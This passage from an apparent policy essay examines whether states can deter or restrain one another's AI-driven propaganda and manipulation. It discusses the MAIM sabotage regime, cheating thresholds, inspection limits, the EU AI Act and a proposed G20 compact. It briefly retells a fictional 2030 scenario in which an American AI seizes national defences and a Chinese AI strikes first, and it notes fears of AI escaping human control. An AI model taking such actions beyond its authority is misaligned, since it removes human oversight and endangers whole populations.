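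His remedy could make rivalry less stable. He discusses the stronger position that autocracy is no longer an acceptable form of government once powerful AI exists. An autocrat who thought American leaders believed this would see a democratic lead in AI as a threat to his survival. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, warn that such fears could tempt a rival to start a preventive war, even if AI never gives anyone a decisive advantage. They list "immaculately designed influence operations" among the things a country might do if it alone had powerful AI. Beijing would see an American campaign to bring democracy to China as an attempt to destroy the state, even though the campaign's supporters would see it as liberation.

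### Manipulation that is too slow to deter

A threat deters only if the other side believes that a particular act will trigger it. Amodei worries that a takeover by surveillance and propaganda might never present a clear moment. If so, there might be no obvious occasion to carry out a nuclear threat. Suppose a rival's campaign lowered support for an alliance by one percentage point a year. After 15 years the alliance might be finished, but the loss in any single year would not justify a war.

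This is also a difficulty for the best-known proposal for deterrence in the age of AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that tried to dominate the world through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, preferably with cyberattacks and with physical strikes only if those failed. Each state would need to know in advance that the others were ready to do this, so that none mistook sabotage for the start of a wider war. The regime would also need controls on chip smuggling and ways for the powers to observe one another's projects.

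Critics doubt that states could tell when to sabotage a rival's AI development. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, notes that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* objects that the red lines for AI development are unclear and that nobody could monitor them. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe than the proposal suggests. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that any such regime would be temporary because chips and algorithms will keep improving.

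Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that states will be tempted to sabotage one another with or without a deterrence regime, and that having one would make this less dangerous.

Even if they are right, the threat applies to building superintelligence, not to most manipulation. A state that runs influence operations with ordinary commercial models does not come close to triggering it. Sabotaging a data centre would not delete a persuasive model small enough to run on a laptop. A state could also use manipulation to weaken its rival's AI industry without any sabotage. A more successful version of the China-linked campaign about American data centres could delay construction without giving Washington an obvious reason to retaliate.

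Mueller divides the ways to prevent an attack into making it fail, threatening to punish it, and rewarding a rival for holding back. He was writing about attacks on AI projects, but the same three apply to manipulation. Punishment works badly against manipulation because no clear event would trigger it and the culprit is often unknown. A government can make manipulation fail without a trigger or a culprit by authenticating its leaders' statements, helping platforms find fake accounts and improving its ability to trace operations, and none of these measures threatens anyone.

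Other defences create a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to feel safe make its rival less safe. A state that builds a persuasive AI to answer foreign propaganda could also use it to produce propaganda, and its rival can't tell which use the state intends. Zweibelson opens with an extreme fictional version set in 2030, in which an American AI takes over the country's defences to protect it. Within 12 hours a Chinese AI concludes that an attack is almost certain and strikes, and the two systems wreck each other and most modern technology.

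Manipulation is most likely to lead quickly to war during an existing crisis. Fearon thinks a planned nuclear attack is a less likely danger than an intense crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first. Fake orders or a forged video could feed that fear. But he suggests that widespread hacking might make war slightly less likely, because commanders who couldn't trust their own systems would hesitate to start a complicated operation. Distrust of information might similarly make a leader hesitate to attack, but it might make one who believes an attack is coming, and has minutes to decide, more likely to strike.

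### Why promises are hard to check

Rivals face each other year after year, so each could refrain from manipulation as long as the other does. Suppose, using the first set of numbers, that each state will go back to manipulation for good if it catches the other cheating. A state that cheats gains 2 a year until it is caught and loses 2 a year afterwards. If states give each year's results 90 per cent of the weight of the previous year's, the permanent loss is worth −20 when it begins. Cheating is then not worthwhile if the chance of getting caught in any one year exceeds about 11 per cent (0.9 × 0.11 × 20 ≈ 2).

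That threshold is fairly low, but it rises quickly if the race does less harm. With *h* at 2.5 instead of 4, the chance would have to exceed 44 per cent. A state also counts as caught only if the victim knows it was responsible and is confident enough to retaliate. Investigators often find the accounts without identifying the government behind them, and the World Economic Forum expects AI agents to make such campaigns still harder to trace. The arrangement also fails if one state expects its lead to become permanent, because that state no longer has to fear what its rival will do next year.

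States could instead inspect one another's AI systems. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses look almost identical and inspectors would have to see secrets to tell them apart. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about the country's tanks or aircraft. To check that a state wasn't using AI for propaganda, they would have to see what its models wrote and who received it. Persuasion is an especially hard case because it can be done with ordinary models. DC Weekly's operators, for example, used an OpenAI model to rewrite articles.

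Brundage is more hopeful about AI in general. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so he thinks inspectors could account for most of the world's computing power and reduce the share used for unknown purposes. This might expose a secret project to train a superintelligence, but not an influence operation that uses a small fraction of one data centre.

A state might also promise restraint without an agreement. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The two main problems they identify are that the country may have less reason to keep its promise once AI has made it far more powerful, and that the president who made the promise may be tempted to break it or be succeeded by someone with different intentions. American voters may also not punish a president for breaking his word to an adversary,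 especially if the country gains. Patell and Guest think reassurance becomes easier when rivals are unsure what American AI can do, because a modest reduction in their fear may be enough to prevent a war.

Among other measures, Patell and Guest sketch a way to write respect for sovereignty into the specifications that tell AI models how to behave. A company could publish a rule that its models must not help anyone covertly manipulate another country's politics. Foreign researchers could test whether the public version obeyed the rule, but they couldn't test a separate copy supplied to the military. And because Patell and Guest address only threats to a state's survival, a government could keep the promise they propose and still run campaigns like the one in the Philippines.

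### Laws and proposed agreements

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, if this materially distorts their behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A companion bot that tricked lonely users out of their savings would clearly break this law. It is less clear whether an AI posing as a neighbour would cause someone significant harm by persuading them to change their vote. A chatbot that persuaded people by listing dozens of claims, some of them wrong, might not count as manipulative.

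The act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so the ban doesn't cover a European army's psychological operations or a contractor who works only on them. If an AI system were sold to both advertisers and the army, the act would still apply when advertisers used it. The EU can fine companies, but it has little power over a foreign intelligence service. In the game, the act raises *c* for private firms but barely changes it for states.

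On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a broader agreement, a "Manchester Compact" on AI for the G20, which includes the United States, China and Russia. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails. People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. And AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of "bad actors".

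Burnham was mainly worried about AI that escapes human control. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, he cited a letter from the AI Security Institute warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. The first guardrail would not stop a government's propaganda, because propagandists also want AI that follows instructions. The fourth would not stop it either, because no government considers its own military a bad actor.

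The other two could help if the details covered influence. Companies could be required to report the influence operations they find, as OpenAI now does voluntarily, and outside experts could test how persuasive a model is before its release. The institute, which is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, knows how to do such tests because it helped run the largest experiments comparing AI with human persuaders.

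Burnham hopes for agreement at the Manchester summit on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. American support is uncertain. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* reports that the United States skipped the 2025 G20 summit in Johannesburg and declined to join its declaration, but later chose AI as a focus of its own G20 summit. The Johannesburg declaration linked the integrity of information to the resilience of democracy, so G20 members have at least discussed the subject in general terms.

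Amodei's proposed taboo deals with propaganda more directly. He wants democracies to use their own bans on mass propaganda and surveillance as a precedent for an international norm against the worst abuses, though he admits that governments have lost interest in international norms. The taboo would cover a ruler who used AI to trap a population under a totalitarian state. It probably wouldn't cover a covert campaign to weaken a foreign alliance, or any operation too small to count as "mass". It also mainly concerns what governments do to their own people, over which other states have little influence. He separately suggests that AI companies publicly promise not to use their products for propaganda, a promise that neither the EU's ban nor the compact's guardrails explicitly include.

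A taboo can work without inspectors, but only if violations are exposed and the violators face consequences. The Philippine campaign was exposed, but those responsible faced hardly any consequences.

Rivals might have more success with a narrower promise to leave certain targets alone, such as public vaccination programmes and the staff who control nuclear weapons. Each side has a great deal to lose and less to gain when these targets are manipulated, and a breach would be easier to recognise than manipulation in general. The promise would have to bind each side's whole government, unlike the CIA's pledge on vaccination programmes, which did not cover the Pentagon.
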